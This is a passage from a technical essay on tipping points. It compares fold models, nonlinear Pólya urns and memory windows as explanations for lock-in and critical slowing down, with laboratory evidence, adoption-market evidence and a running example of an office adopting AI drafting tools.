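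D'Souza and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from two ecological models, with measurement noise added. The method needs recoveries at two or more known values of the driver, and it fails if the system is already flickering between two states. An office that had run a free trial at two prices would have roughly the right kind of data.

### Yeast and cyanobacteria

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) tested the prediction on laboratory populations of budding yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast digests table sugar outside its cells, so each cell benefits from sugar its neighbours have broken down. Growth per cell is about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, which creates the positive feedback. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. The dilution factor, 750 if they moved one part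 in 750, acted as a death rate and was the driver.

At each of eight dilution factors, they started yeast cultures at many different densities and watched which survived. This let them map the stable and unstable densities directly. At a factor of 250, the yeast always reached a stable density. From 500 to 1,600 it was bistable and could either survive or die out, and at higher factors every population died out. To test resilience separately, they added salt for one day to cultures at factors between 250 and 825. Populations at the lower factors recovered, but those at the higher factors went extinct, even though they were still far from the fold.

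To measure the indicators, Dai and colleagues let populations settle at a fixed dilution factor, then followed at least 46 replicates for five days. As the dilution factor approached the fold, the standard deviation of density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average density, more than quadrupled. Both began to rise at a factor of around 1,000. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated increased from less than two days to more than a week, with most of the increase above a factor of 1,200. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as a warning sign, showed no consistent change.

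This is strong evidence for the theory, because the experimenters had located the fold independently. But they compared separate populations at different distances from the fold, with dozens of copies of each, whereas an office has only one history. Dai and colleagues also pointed out that an earlier experiment, which had found warning signals in water fleas, had probably crossed a gradual threshold with no catastrophic jump. If so, that experiment showed slowing without a fold.

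Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, followed single populations towards collapse. They grew cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, in two tanks. Too much light harms these cells, but a dense population survives strong light because the cells shade one another. The team raised the light a little every day. Every four or five days they flushed each tank with fresh medium, removing 3–5% of the population, and measured how fast it grew back over the next 18 to 20 hours.

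Each tank went through six of these disturbances in about a month. In both, the recovery rate began to fall far from the collapse and tended to fall faster near it, as the square root implies. The combined test gave a p-value of 0.001 for the decline, and 0.015 without the last disturbance before the collapse. Population density, meanwhile, stayed fairly high until the end.

The indirect indicators did less well. Autocorrelation rose significantly but varied a lot from day to day, and variance showed no significant trend. Under the formula V = s²/(2k), changes in the size of the shocks could have hidden a trend in variance, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Veraart and colleagues concluded that recovery rates could help rank systems from resilient to fragile but couldn't predict the date of a collapse, because random shocks set it off before the system reached the fold.

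Their evidence that the collapse was a fold came from models of light-stressed cyanobacteria. A later experiment, reported in *Hysteresis in an Experimental Phytoplankton Population*, supports this interpretation because it found hysteresis between two stable states in such a population.

### Folds in models of technology adoption

Economists had put folds into adoption models well before AI adoption became a subject. Heinrich (2015), in *A Discontinuity Model of Technological Change*, gives a short route from ordinary assumptions to the cubic. A user base S grows faster the more users it already has, up to a capacity z, and a fixed running cost c works against it:

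dS/dt = S²(1 − S/z) − c.

Substituting S = x + z/3 removes the squared term and, apart from a change in the unit of time, gives the cubic model with x in place of y, p = z²/3, and h rising as the cost falls. If z is 1, the high-use state vanishes when the cost rises above 4/27, or about 0.15. Two thirds of potential users still have the technology at that point, and then the network collapses to nothing. Starting from no users, adoption begins only if the cost falls to zero, for instance because a vendor gives the product away to the first few customers.

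Heinrich then simulated people who look only at their own contacts. When everyone was connected to everyone else, the simulation reduced to the original model. In other networks, some neighbourhoods could keep the technology while others went without it, so the total share can hide different local shares.

Network effects are the case with the most economic research behind it. Cabral (1990) noted in *On the adoption of innovations with 'network' externalities* that network effects can make adoption discontinuous even when costs change smoothly, and later gave the exact conditions for this in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*. In this model, a person who values the technology at v gets a benefit of v·(1 − w + w·n), where n is the fraction of people who have adopted and w is the weight of the network in the benefit. Everyone whose benefit exceeds the current cost adopts. Across people,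 v follows a bell curve, and the cost falls over time.

Adoption rises smoothly if w is small, but it has to jump if w is above a threshold that depends on how much people differ. Cabral illustrated this with an average v of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, for which w = 0.25 gives a smooth path and w = 0.5 gives a jump. The condition in the chapter puts the threshold at about 0.38. With w = 0.5, adoption rises gradually to about 10% as the cost falls to 3.45, then jumps to about 92%. If people are very similar, adoption jumps even when network effects are mild, because they all reach the point of adopting at nearly the same cost.

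High adoption is already a possible equilibrium before the fold, and people who expected each other to adopt could move there early. Cabral regarded waiting until the low equilibrium disappears as the most reasonable of a continuum of possible paths. If people coordinate sooner, they jump while the low equilibrium is still stable, and recovery may not have slowed much beforehand to give a warning.

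Adoption in the model is also irreversible, so a temporary surge in users can't fade and there is no recovery time to measure. If people can instead drop the technology, and they respond to last period's number of users, Cabral's equations imply that the fraction of a small disturbance that survives from one period to the next rises from 0.33 at a cost of 3.6 to 0.60 at 3.5 and 0.87 at 3.46, and reaches 1 at the fold. Critical slowing down therefore appears in an economic model with no cubic term, provided that people can drop the technology.

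Cabral looked for such a jump in the spread of fax machines in the United States, where the number in use rose sharply around 1987. A steep rise alone is weak evidence of one, because word of mouth or differences between buyers can produce an S-shaped curve without network effects. Cabral therefore proposed looking at average use per adopter. If buyers differ and network effects are strong, average use should rise at first, as each user gains people to fax, and fall later, as less keen users join. Pages per machine did rise and then fall. But offices had often shared early machines, and as prices dropped, each machine had fewer users. Use per person may therefore have kept rising, which would fit word of mouth combined with network effects.

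In Loch and Huberman's *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (1999), buyers choose repeatedly between an old technology and a new one, so they can go back. Both technologies improve gradually and become more useful as more people use them, and people judge their performance with some error. This produces two stable patterns of use, with sudden shifts from one to the other. If the system strongly resists switching, people adopt the new technology only some time after its performance has caught up with the old one's, but if resistance is low, they may adopt it before it catches up.

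In the cubic, h is the new technology's lead in performance. Without noise, the population can't leave the old technology until h reaches 0.016, well past parity. But when p is small, the valleys are shallow, and errors of judgement can move the population to the new technology while h is still slightly negative. Such a switch happens before the recovery rate reaches zero.

A few researchers have fitted a cusp to real adoption records. Lange, Oliva and McDade (2000), in *An Algorithm for Estimating Multivariate Catastrophe Models*, presented GEMCAT II, a program for doing this. Each of the three quantities in the cubic can be a weighted mixture of several measured variables, and the program estimates the weights. They tested it on simulated data and found that it could reliably tell a cusp from a linear model. The simulations included 61,250 data sets in a study of how unreliable measurements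 affect the weights. They then applied the program to 34 quarters of data on organisations choosing between competing software standards, and judged the results consistent with the economics of network effects.

The same three researchers published *Technological choice and network externalities* (2001), a cusp analysis of how firms adopt software under competing operating systems. In *The Estimation of a Cusp Model to Describe the Adoption of Word for Windows* (2004), they studied two panels of organisations that had been running Microsoft Word under DOS or on a Macintosh. They read the results as clear support for bandwagon behaviour and concluded that the usual S-shaped curve is the wrong model for such markets.

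That conclusion is stronger than a good cusp fit can justify. A cusp model can beat a linear one even when adoption follows a smooth S-shaped curve, which has no fold. Choosing weights for several variables also makes a close fit easier to get. Most organisations that moved to Windows had no reason to go back, so records of the move provide little evidence about hysteresis, which would best distinguish a fold from a steep but reversible rise. Fitting a model to adoption levels also doesn't measure how quickly an organisation returns to its old software after briefly trying new software, so it can't show whether recovery slowed before the switch.

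## When an urn slows down too

An urn and a fold model can share one response function and differ only in how much of the past still counts. The physicists Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, studied an urn in which the next person picks option A with probability

f(z) = z − (z − 1/2)³ + p·(z − 1/2) + h,

where z is A's share of all choices so far. With y for z − 1/2, this gives f(z) − z = −y³ + p·y + h, so after n choices the next one changes the share by an average of

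(−y³ + p·y + h)/(n + 1).

The numerator is the cubic from the fold model, so the stable shares, the unstable share and the folds are all in the same places. Only the denominator is new, and it weakens the push as the record grows.

The slope of the response function at a stable share is f' = 1 − (3y² − p), so the fold model's recovery rate k equals 1 − f'. With p = 0.12 and h = 0, the low stable share is about 15% and the slope there is 0.76. Nakayama and Mori wrote about correlations, not recovery times, so the recovery times below are derived from their formula, mostly at this slope.

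### An old urn recovers slowly

Suppose something pushes the share a small distance x away from a stable value. Each further choice changes x by about −(1 − f')·x/n on average. If the number of choices grows by 1%, x therefore shrinks by (1 − f')%, and over longer stretches

x is proportional to n^−(1 − f').

At a slope of 0.76 the exponent is 0.24, so n must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, for the disturbance to halve. A disturbance at the thousandth report halves by about the 18,000th and falls to a quarter of its original size by about the 320,000th. Franchini gives the same exponent for urns with a straight-line response.

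Suppose an office is at its stable AI share of 15% when the vendor offers a free month, and its analysts use AI for all of the next 100 reports. AI's stock share rises to 23% if the office had written 1,000 reports before the offer, but by less than one point if it had written 10,000. In the office with 1,000 earlier reports, AI's share of new reports drops from 100% to about 22% as soon as the offer ends, then falls back to 15% as slowly as the stock share does.

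Successive readings also become more alike. After 1,000 reports, 97.7% of a deviation remains 100 reports later, and after 10,000 reports, 99.8% remains. Slower recovery and higher autocorrelation are standard signs of an approaching fold, but here they come from age alone, because the response function hasn't changed since the first day.

Variance across repeated histories falls as choices accumulate, whereas it would rise before a fold in the cubic model. The nth choice shifts the share by at most 1/n, so new choices add less and less randomness while recovery keeps removing what earlier choices added. When the slope f' is above one half, the variance falls as n^(−2(1 − f')), which agrees with Nakayama and Mori's result for the symmetric case, h = 0. At a slope of 0.76, ten times as many choices leave about a third of the variance.

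These formulas hold for large n, and n can need to be very large. Mori and Hisakado calculated exact probabilities for a similar S-shaped urn up to 400,000 choices and used them to estimate the exponent. Most of their estimates matched the expected value. For some strengths of social influence slightly above the threshold for two stable shares, the estimates were far off, and Mori and Hisakado suspected that 400,000 choices were too few.

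### From choices to years

Time in an urn model is measured by the number of draws rather than by the calendar. *Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model* (2026) makes this explicit for a group that takes in new members, which is a nonlinear urn when time is measured by the group's growth (the "growth clock"). Above a threshold, the group's composition settles at one of two stable values. A group whose founders are all alike can still drift to the value farther from its starting composition, although this becomes very unlikely if there are many founders.

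To convert to years, let the total number of choices grow at a continuous rate r. Then ln n rises by r every year, and a disturbance fades at the rate

r·(1 − f') per year.

At a slope of 0.76, the recovery time is about 6 years if the total doubles every year (r = 0.69) and about 44 years if it grows by 10% a year (r = 0.095).

One office can produce both figures without anyone changing their habits. If it writes the same number of reports every year, its record doubles in the second year and grows by 10% in the eleventh. An observer who saw the recovery time increase sevenfold and assumed the cubic fold model would conclude that the office had gone 97% of the way to a fold, so a maturing market can look like one that is about to jump. Dividing each recovery rate by the growth rate of the record gives 0.24 in both years and removes the false alarm, but only someone who knows that the whole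 record counts would think to do this.

### A response function that drifts

In critical slowing down proper, 1 − f' itself goes to zero. That can happen in an urn if the response function changes, for instance because a falling price raises h. Its curve then shifts until it is tangent to the diagonal, at the same value of h as the fold.

| Driver h | Slope at the low stable share | Growth in total choices that halves a disturbance |
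|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 18-fold |
| 0.009 | 0.85 | 100-fold |
| 0.0144 | 0.93 | about 30,000-fold |
| 0.01575 | 0.975 | about 10^12-fold |
| 0.016 | 1 | no fixed factor |

So this urn does slow down critically when time is measured as ln n, where n is the size of the record. Its recovery time is 1/(1 − f') units of ln n, numerically the same as the fold model's recovery time in weeks. But the record must grow 2.7-fold for each unit, so the late stages are unobservable. At the fold itself, ignoring chance, the record would have to grow more than 10^70-fold to halve a shortfall of one percentage point.

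The jump is just as slow. At h = 0.020, the fold model takes about 36 weeks to climb from 30% to 80%. The same climb in the urn takes 36 units of ln n, which means the total number of choices has to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^15. AI's share of new choices wouldn't jump either, because f(z) is never more than four percentage points above z during the climb. A steeper response function would speed all of this up. With this response function, a price that fell over a few years would pass the fold long before the stock share had adjusted to it, so there would be no usable warning and not much of a jump.

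Nakayama and Mori measured the slowing by how much the first choice still influences later ones. Their correlation function C is the probability that a later person picks A if the first person did, minus the same probability if the first person didn't. When there is one stable share, C falls to zero as n^−(1 − f'). When there are two, C levels off above zero, because the first choice permanently changes the odds of settling at each share.

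At the boundary between these cases C changes only with the logarithm of n. In the symmetric case the boundary is p = 0, and to a first approximation

C = 1/√(½·ln(n + 1) + 1).

This is 0.47 after a thousand choices and 0.36 after a million. At a slope of 0.76, the same thousandfold growth would cut C by a factor of about five. With a built-in advantage for one option, C approaches √(3p) instead, and the remaining gap shrinks like 1/ln n. For p = 0.12 that limit is 0.6, the distance between the shares of 30% and 90% that are available at the fold. (The approximation treats the random part of each choice as small, so that the first choice decides the outcome.)

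Nakayama and Mori define a correlation length of 1/(1 − f') on either side of the boundary, in units of ln n. In the symmetric case it is 1/|p| for negative p and 1/(2p) for positive p, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. When p is close to zero, the ratio of C to its value at p = 0 after the same number of choices depends only on ln n divided by this length. The ratio follows one curve for positive p and another for negative p. Nakayama and Mori confirmed this numerically with a million choices. The corresponding formula for changes in h, which would cover a change in price, did not fit their numbers.

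The symmetric case shows critical slowing down with no jump after it. As p passes zero, the even split loses its stability and two stable shares move apart gradually. The office rule of asking three colleagues behaves the same way. When analysts follow the majority of their sample 80% of the time, the slope at the even split is 0.90, and the number of reports must grow about a thousandfold to halve a disturbance. At 82%, just below the threshold for two stable shares, the slope is 0.96 and the number must grow more than 30 million-fold.

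The boundary is hard to see even in large simulations. Nakayama and Mori could not see the transition directly in their results for a million choices. Mori and Hisakado simulated five million choices for an asymmetric urn, and C was still 0.56, above their estimated limit of about 0.50.

### When only recent choices count

Now suppose that analysts give less weight to older reports, and that each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fraction 1/M. The total weight levels off at M, and the share, weighted in this way, follows

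z(n+1) = z(n) + (X − z(n))/M,

where X is again 1 if the new report uses AI and 0 otherwise. The only difference from the ordinary urn is that the divisor has stopped growing. A small disturbance now fades at a constant rate of (1 − f')/M per choice, however old the office is. With M = 50 and a slope of 0.76, the recovery time is about 208 reports.

If time is measured in periods of M choices, the average movement of the share is dy/dt = −y³ + p·y + h, which is exactly the fold model. For an office that writes M reports a week, the recovery time is four weeks at h = 0 and lengthens as the price falls, just as in the fold model. The two families therefore differ in memory. The model is an urn, with permanent effects of early luck, when the window covers the whole record, and a fold with noise when the window is shorter.

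Each choice is still random, so the model generates its own noise. Over one period, this noise moves the share by a typical amount s, where s² = z(1 − z)/M. The shocks of 0.2 percentage points in the fold model's variance table are about what chance alone would produce with M = 32,000. With M = 50, the shocks would be five percentage points, and the office would probably leave the low state by chance well before the price reached the fold.

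Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2021), in *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviors of autocorrelation function*, worked out how gradual forgetting changes Pólya's original urn. With complete memory and one starting ball of each colour, the first draw changes the probability of every later draw by one third. If the starting balls keep their weight but added balls lose theirs exponentially with M = 50, that influence fades with a recovery time of 1,300 draws. Any exponential forgetting, however slow, makes the first draw's influence temporary.

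Slower forgetting need not end lock-in. Mori and colleagues also let the weight of a choice fall as a power of its age, (1 + age)^−γ. If γ is above 1, the first choice is eventually forgotten. If γ is below 1, some of its influence remains for ever, and nobody could recover the underlying probabilities even from an infinitely long record. With γ = 1/2, a choice made 99 steps ago has a tenth of the weight of the latest one, so people could discount the past that heavily and still be influenced by the first choice.

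Other models use a sharp cut-off. In *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020), each added ball leaves the urn after exactly M steps. The recovery rate is again constant, but it is about twice as high near a fold, because the average remembered choice is only half a window old. At a slope of 0.76, the rate is 0.53/M instead of 0.24/M. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) uses the same rule to generate random networks and notes that the process is identical to one with complete memory during the first M steps, because no ball has left yet. A record shorter than the window therefore can't show whether memory is limited.

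### Escaping from lock-in

With a finite window, the steps in the share never shrink, so a long enough run of unusual choices can always move it past the unstable point. Lock-in is therefore temporary, but it may last longer than the market does. For the cubic with p = 0.12 and h = 0, the standard small-noise estimate of the wait for a crossing is roughly 170,000 choices if M is 100 and 11 million if M is 200.

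Hisakado and Mori (2014), in *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*, studied escape from lock-in when voters see only the last r votes. Some voters are herders, who copy the majority of the votes they see, and the others vote independently and are right 60% of the time. If voters could see every earlier vote, the wrong candidate could stay ahead for good when herders made up more than one sixth of voters. In an earlier paper, Hisakado and Mori had concluded that this also happens with a finite window of three or more votes, but they had used an approximation that averages out chance. They withdrew that conclusion in the 2014 paper, because with any finite window the majority keeps switching between right and wrong.

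With half the voters herding, their simulations reached the long-run average after about 200 votes for r = 5, about 1,000 for r = 11, and on the order of 100,000 for r = 51. Escaping a wrong majority at r = 101 took about a million votes. They also give a formula in which the wait grows exponentially with r, but it assumes that nearly all voters herd. When only half do, it does not give a usable estimate, since for r = 101 it gives over 10^35 votes.

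A long window also has an advantage, because it makes the right majority last much longer than the wrong one. In the long run, voters got about 65% of votes right with r = 5 and about 80% with r = 51. A window that started short and grew with the logarithm of the number of votes combined the advantages of short and long windows. The population could leave wrong majorities early, when leaving was easy, and ended up with the right one. Permanent lock-in therefore requires memory that lasts and grows fast enough.

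The best-known model of this kind is about ants. Colonies with two identical food sources tend to crowd onto one and later switch to the other. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, explained this by assuming that ants recruit one another and occasionally change source on their own, and applied the idea to restaurants and financial markets. Mori and colleagues show that Pólya's urn with a sharp window of r choices becomes Kirman's model of r ants if the choice that drops out of the window is random instead of the oldest.

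Only ants that change source alone can move the average in this model, because recruitment is as likely to convert an ant one way as the other. If each ant changes source alone at a rate ε, the average returns to an even split at a rate of 2ε. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020) found in *Schrödinger's ants* that the typical time between switches is therefore 1/(2ε), whatever the strength of recruitment. With ε at 1% a week, a colony takes about 50 weeks to switch. With recruitment ten times as strong, in their units, an evenly divided colony crowds onto one source in only about four weeks.

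Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, showed that chance creates the ants' two crowded states, which only resemble the two valleys of a fold model. Without chance, the model has one stable equilibrium, the even split. Chance causes crowding because it is strongest when the colony is evenly divided and almost disappears when all the ants are at one source. The effect vanishes above a critical population size. If an analyst surrounded by users of the other method is a hundred times as likely to be converted by one of them as to change alone, the critical size is 100. An office of forty would then swing between nearly all AI and nearly none, while a firm of 400 would mostly stay near an even split.

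Recovery can slow without limit in this model even though it has no fold, because the rate 2ε falls towards zero as lone changes become rarer. At ε = 0 the crowded states are absorbing, and Moran and colleagues note that the whole population can then end up at one source in a finite time. Any finite window combined with pure copying can also end in monopoly, because after M choices of the same kind in a row, the other kind has left the window and nobody can copy it. Pólya's urn with complete memory never reaches such a monopoly. A short memory therefore makes lock-in temporary only if people sometimes choose one option even when every choice they see is for the other.

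An outside pressure can also make leaving more likely the longer a stay lasts. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026), for example, adds a food source that runs down as the colony uses it.

### Where there is nothing to slow

Arthur's random walk has none of these recovery rates. Between the barriers it is a fair coin-tossing game, so a lead of five that came from a promotion has no tendency to fade, and nothing about the walk changes as lock-in gets near. In Pólya's urn with complete memory, the average effect of a disturbance also never fades, whatever the urn's age, because the response function lies on the diagonal and has a slope of 1 at every share.

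Some urns do have a stable equilibrium and lose it without slowing. In Hisakado and Mori's model of voters with complete memory, as the fraction of herders falls gradually from one half, the share of correct votes in the wrong-majority state rises from 30% towards 50%. Herders respond only to which side is ahead, so the response function is flat on either side of the even split, and its slope at the stable share stays at zero. Small disturbances therefore keep halving each time the number of recorded votes doubles. When herders make up one sixth of voters, the share reaches 50%, the majority flips, and the probability of a correct vote jumps to 67%. A fold model with the same step in its response function would also lose its equilibrium without slowing.

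Critical slowing down can therefore occur in both urn and fold models. It requires a stable equilibrium whose pull weakens smoothly to zero. Arthur's random walk has no such equilibrium, but an urn with a smooth response function does, and recovery towards it slows as the response curve moves towards the diagonal.

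## Telling the two apart from adoption records

Recovery can slow in both urn and fold models, so slowing in an adoption record isn't enough to tell them apart. Five other tests can help, some for a second stable share and others for long memory. An analyst needs both kinds because an urn and a fold model can have the same stable shares.

### Rest or drift before the change

With a fold, the share stays close to a stable value until it jumps, whereas an urn's share moves most at the start and then less and less. So the analyst should look first at how the share moved before the big change.

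The contest between Betamax and VHS had no such stable period. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and a consortium that included JVC launched VHS about 18 months later. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) puts VHS's market share at 39% in 1977. VHS led by 1979 and kept gaining, and Sony abandoned Betamax in 1988. VHS's share was changing from the time it launched, so the gradual loss of a stable state can't explain the outcome. A fold model could still describe this market, because in that model a share that starts away from every stable value also starts changing immediately.

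The use of small coal wagons in Britain did stay stable for a long time. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915, yet they stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Puffert cites an estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and collieries owned many of them. The change came quickly after nationalisation.

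A long period of stability followed by a quick change is consistent with a fold, but a large enough shock can produce the same pattern however far the system is from one. Nationalisation, which abruptly changed who owned the wagons, may have been such a shock. To argue for a fold, an analyst would also have to find a driver that had been moving slowly towards a threshold.

An urn with a long history can also look stable while its share is still changing, because each new report barely affects the total. Suppose an office uses the three-colleague rule with p = 0.9 and has written a million reports, 60% of them with AI. Its stock share is rising toward 85%, but hardly moves from year to year. AI's share of new reports is 61.8%, whereas the stock and flow shares would be equal if the share were stable. The analyst would need nearly 3,000 new reports for that 1.8-point gap to equal two standard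 errors.

### Parallel histories

A market normally happens only once, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same one several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In this study, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The site showed the songs in random order in the first experiment and, in the second, ranked them by downloads for visitors to the eight worlds.

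In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The starting conditions were equal, so chance and social influence must have produced the extra differences. It is less clear whether those differences would have lasted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt (2019) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and compared the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking in the independent group. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.78,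 against a benchmark of about 0.79 for people choosing without social information. The worlds were still converging when the experiment stopped. With the ranked list, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, so the case for full self-correction is weaker there.

Van de Rijt's seven-question experiment, mentioned earlier, ran long enough for the shares to settle. The less appealing answer to each question started with a false share of about 93%. The first hundred participants chose it only about half the time, and over roughly 3,500 choices per question, the more appealing answer won a majority in all seven cases. The more appealing answer also won when neither had a head start. The same answer therefore won from two very different starting points, which suggests a single stable share.

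A further version limited what people could choose. Each participant saw only the answers that two randomly selected predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the computer entered it automatically. Let z be the share of the less appealing answer, and let a be the chance that somebody who sees both answers picks it. The response function is then

f(z) = z² + 2z(1 − z)·a, which gives f(z) − z = (2a − 1)·z(1 − z).

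The less appealing answer gains share if a is above one half and loses share otherwise. In two of the seven questions a was 54% and 55%, and van de Rijt counted those two as locked in. In the other five it was between 35% and 43%, but the formula implies that even those would recover very slowly. If a stayed at 42%, the number of choices would have to grow about ten-million-fold for a share of 93% to fall to 50%. Restricted access to the minority option can therefore keep a bad choice in place for as long as anyone is likely to observe it, even when the response function has no stable share there.

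Different final shares are consistent with a fold model, because offices that start in different basins end at different shares even without chance. If the offices all started at the same share, that explanation fails, but a fold model with noise can still produce different endings when they start near the unstable share, where early chance events can determine the outcome. Later records are more informative, because offices switch sides less and less often when each choice depends on all past choices, but not when it depends only on recent ones.

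### Measuring the response function in experiments

An analyst who can measure the response function can find the possible endings from the points where it crosses the diagonal, without waiting for histories to end. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, measured the response function using two-choice quiz questions. In the larger of their experiments, two groups of 52 students took turns at 120 questions. The experiment varied the memory window directly by having each student answer a question first without help, then after seeing the group's latest answer, then the latest 5, 11 and 21, and finally all the earlier answers.

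When students had no help, 54 of the 240 sequences of answers ended with under 25% or over 75% correct. That number rose to 95 when students saw the last five answers and to 179 when they saw all the earlier ones. The wrong answer became popular only where few students knew the right one. Where students without help had split almost evenly, 16 of 43 sequences ended with a majority for the wrong answer when students saw all the earlier answers. Where at least 75% had been right without help, none of the 46 sequences ended that way.

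Fifty-two students are too few to show that a wrong majority lasts. The evidence for that comes from a simulation of a million people who follow the copying rule Mori and colleagues measured. Students who saw five answers also had less information than those who saw fifty, so the shorter window may not explain the whole difference.

Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015) controlled what people knew more tightly in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*. Students guessed which of two urns the experimenters had picked. Each student saw the current count of guesses and the colour of one ball, which indicated the correct urn with a known probability. When that probability was 5/9, the measured response function crossed the diagonal three times, so there were two stable shares. At 8/9 it crossed only once. At 6/9 it seemed to touch the diagonal, and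 at 7/9 it came so close that the number of crossings was unclear within the error bars.

The team also tested for a second stable share by checking whether the influence of the first guess persisted. At 5/9 and 6/9, the correlation with the first guess stayed around 0.25 over 63 guesses. At 7/9 and 8/9 it fell, but about 60 guesses were too few to show whether it was going to zero, so the team used the measured response functions to extend the sequences to a million guesses. At 7/9 the correlation was still above zero after a million guesses, although its slope suggested that it would eventually vanish.

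Hino and colleagues estimated that even in the clearest single-crossing case, the test would need 1,600 sequences, or nearly 100,000 guesses, to be sure of the count. They had a quarter as many. Longer sequences would have helped less, because the share soon settles and later guesses add no information about the rest of the curve.

Measured response functions predict outcomes fairly well. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, estimated them for 57 questions from three experiments and correctly predicted for 51 of them whether the less appealing option could keep a majority. In one experiment, people gave their opinions on political statements after learning only which party's supporters agreed more. The predictions were correct for all 20 statements, 19 of which locked in. All six errors came from an experiment with trivia questions, where 100 participants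 may have been too few for false majorities to disappear. The main analysis estimated the response functions and tested the predictions on the same data, but a check on separate data gave similar results.

### Response functions from market records

Market data rarely contain more than one history. Franchini gives a formula for recovering the response function from a single path of the stock share:

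f(z) = z + dz/d(ln n),

where n is the number of choices so far. In effect, the analyst plots the flow share against the stock share. If the stock share of AI drafts rises from 30% to 33% while the record grows from 1,000 to 1,100 reports, 63 of the 100 new reports used AI, so f is about 0.63 when z is a little over 0.31.

The formula works only for shares that the market has passed through, and a market at rest provides only one point. Noise requires a further estimation step. More seriously, the formula assumes that the response function stays fixed. If AI's price was falling during those 100 reports, the price, rather than earlier choices, may explain the high flow share. Separating the two effects requires observing the same share under different conditions, or different shares under the same conditions. The cusp models fitted to software adoption have a similar problem.

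The shape of the adoption curve doesn't settle the matter. Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2019), in *Dynamic increasing returns and innovation diffusion*, calibrated urns to the spread of motor ships in several European countries and found that urns can reproduce the logistic curve, the familiar S-shape of many technologies' growth. It is easy to see how. Suppose the response function is

f(z) = z + c·z(1 − z), with c between 0 and 1.

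If the total number of choices grows at a constant rate, the average share follows a logistic curve exactly. But this urn's only stable share is 100%, so early luck affects only the timing. A model with no memory can also produce the same curve. A good fit to an S-shape is therefore not evidence of lock-in or of an urn.

Kattuman and Lewis assumed a response function instead of estimating one. They treated the market as a Pólya urn, with the current shares as the starting balls and the year's growth as the number of balls added at each draw. The beta distribution for the final share then gives each firm's chance of dominance, which they defined as a long-run share of at least 95%. For 1977, this gave Betamax about a 13% chance on the higher of their two estimates, and VHS about 2%.

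The problem with the method is that VHS's share kept rising, while in Pólya's urn the expected change in share is always zero. The low probability for the eventual winner doesn't refute the method, since unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. The method also treats all growth as stronger feedback, even growth caused by falling prices. Kattuman and Lewis chose the linear urn as a cautious assumption and presented their result as a bound on the chance of dominance. That is a reasonable use of the method, but it can't show whether the market behaved like Pólya's urn.

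### The timing of shocks

In an urn with complete memory, a shock of fixed size has less effect as adopters accumulate. Suppose the office has the cubic response function with h = 0, where the stable AI share is 15% and the unstable one is 50%. An unbroken run of AI reports must then be at least 70% as long as the existing record to tip the office into high use. That is 700 reports if the office has already written 1,000, and 7,000 if it has written 10,000.

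With gradual forgetting (M = 50), a run of 100 AI reports raises the weighted share from 15% to about 89% and tips the office, whether it is one year old or twenty. The size of the shock needed depends on the distance to the fold, so smaller shocks are enough as the driver rises.

An analyst who finds several similar shocks at different dates can compare their effects on the share, which should shrink over time in an urn and grow in a market approaching a fold. The comparison only works if the shocks involve the same number of choices. A free month for every customer affects more choices as the market grows, so its effect on the share needn't shrink even in an urn.

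A drifting response function can also make an urn look like a fold model. When the driver h is 0.0144, the urn tips after a run only about 16% as long as the record. If h rises from 0 to 0.0144 while the record grows less than about fourfold, the run needed to tip the urn gets shorter, as it would in a fold model.

Researchers have created suitable shocks, but not at several dates. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a successor to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity partway through, so the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt re-examined the 20 pairs in which the swap had promoted the worse song, and found that that song's advantage shrank in every pair. The two findings are compatible because false popularity brought a song extra downloads, but not enough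 to maintain its lead. The inversion happened only once in each world, so nobody knows whether an earlier one would have had a longer effect. Repeating the experiment with inversions at several dates would test this directly.

### Reversing the driver

An urn with no fold can appear to show hysteresis, a gap between the conditions at which adoption jumps forward and those at which it jumps back, so apparent hysteresis is not decisive evidence of a fold.

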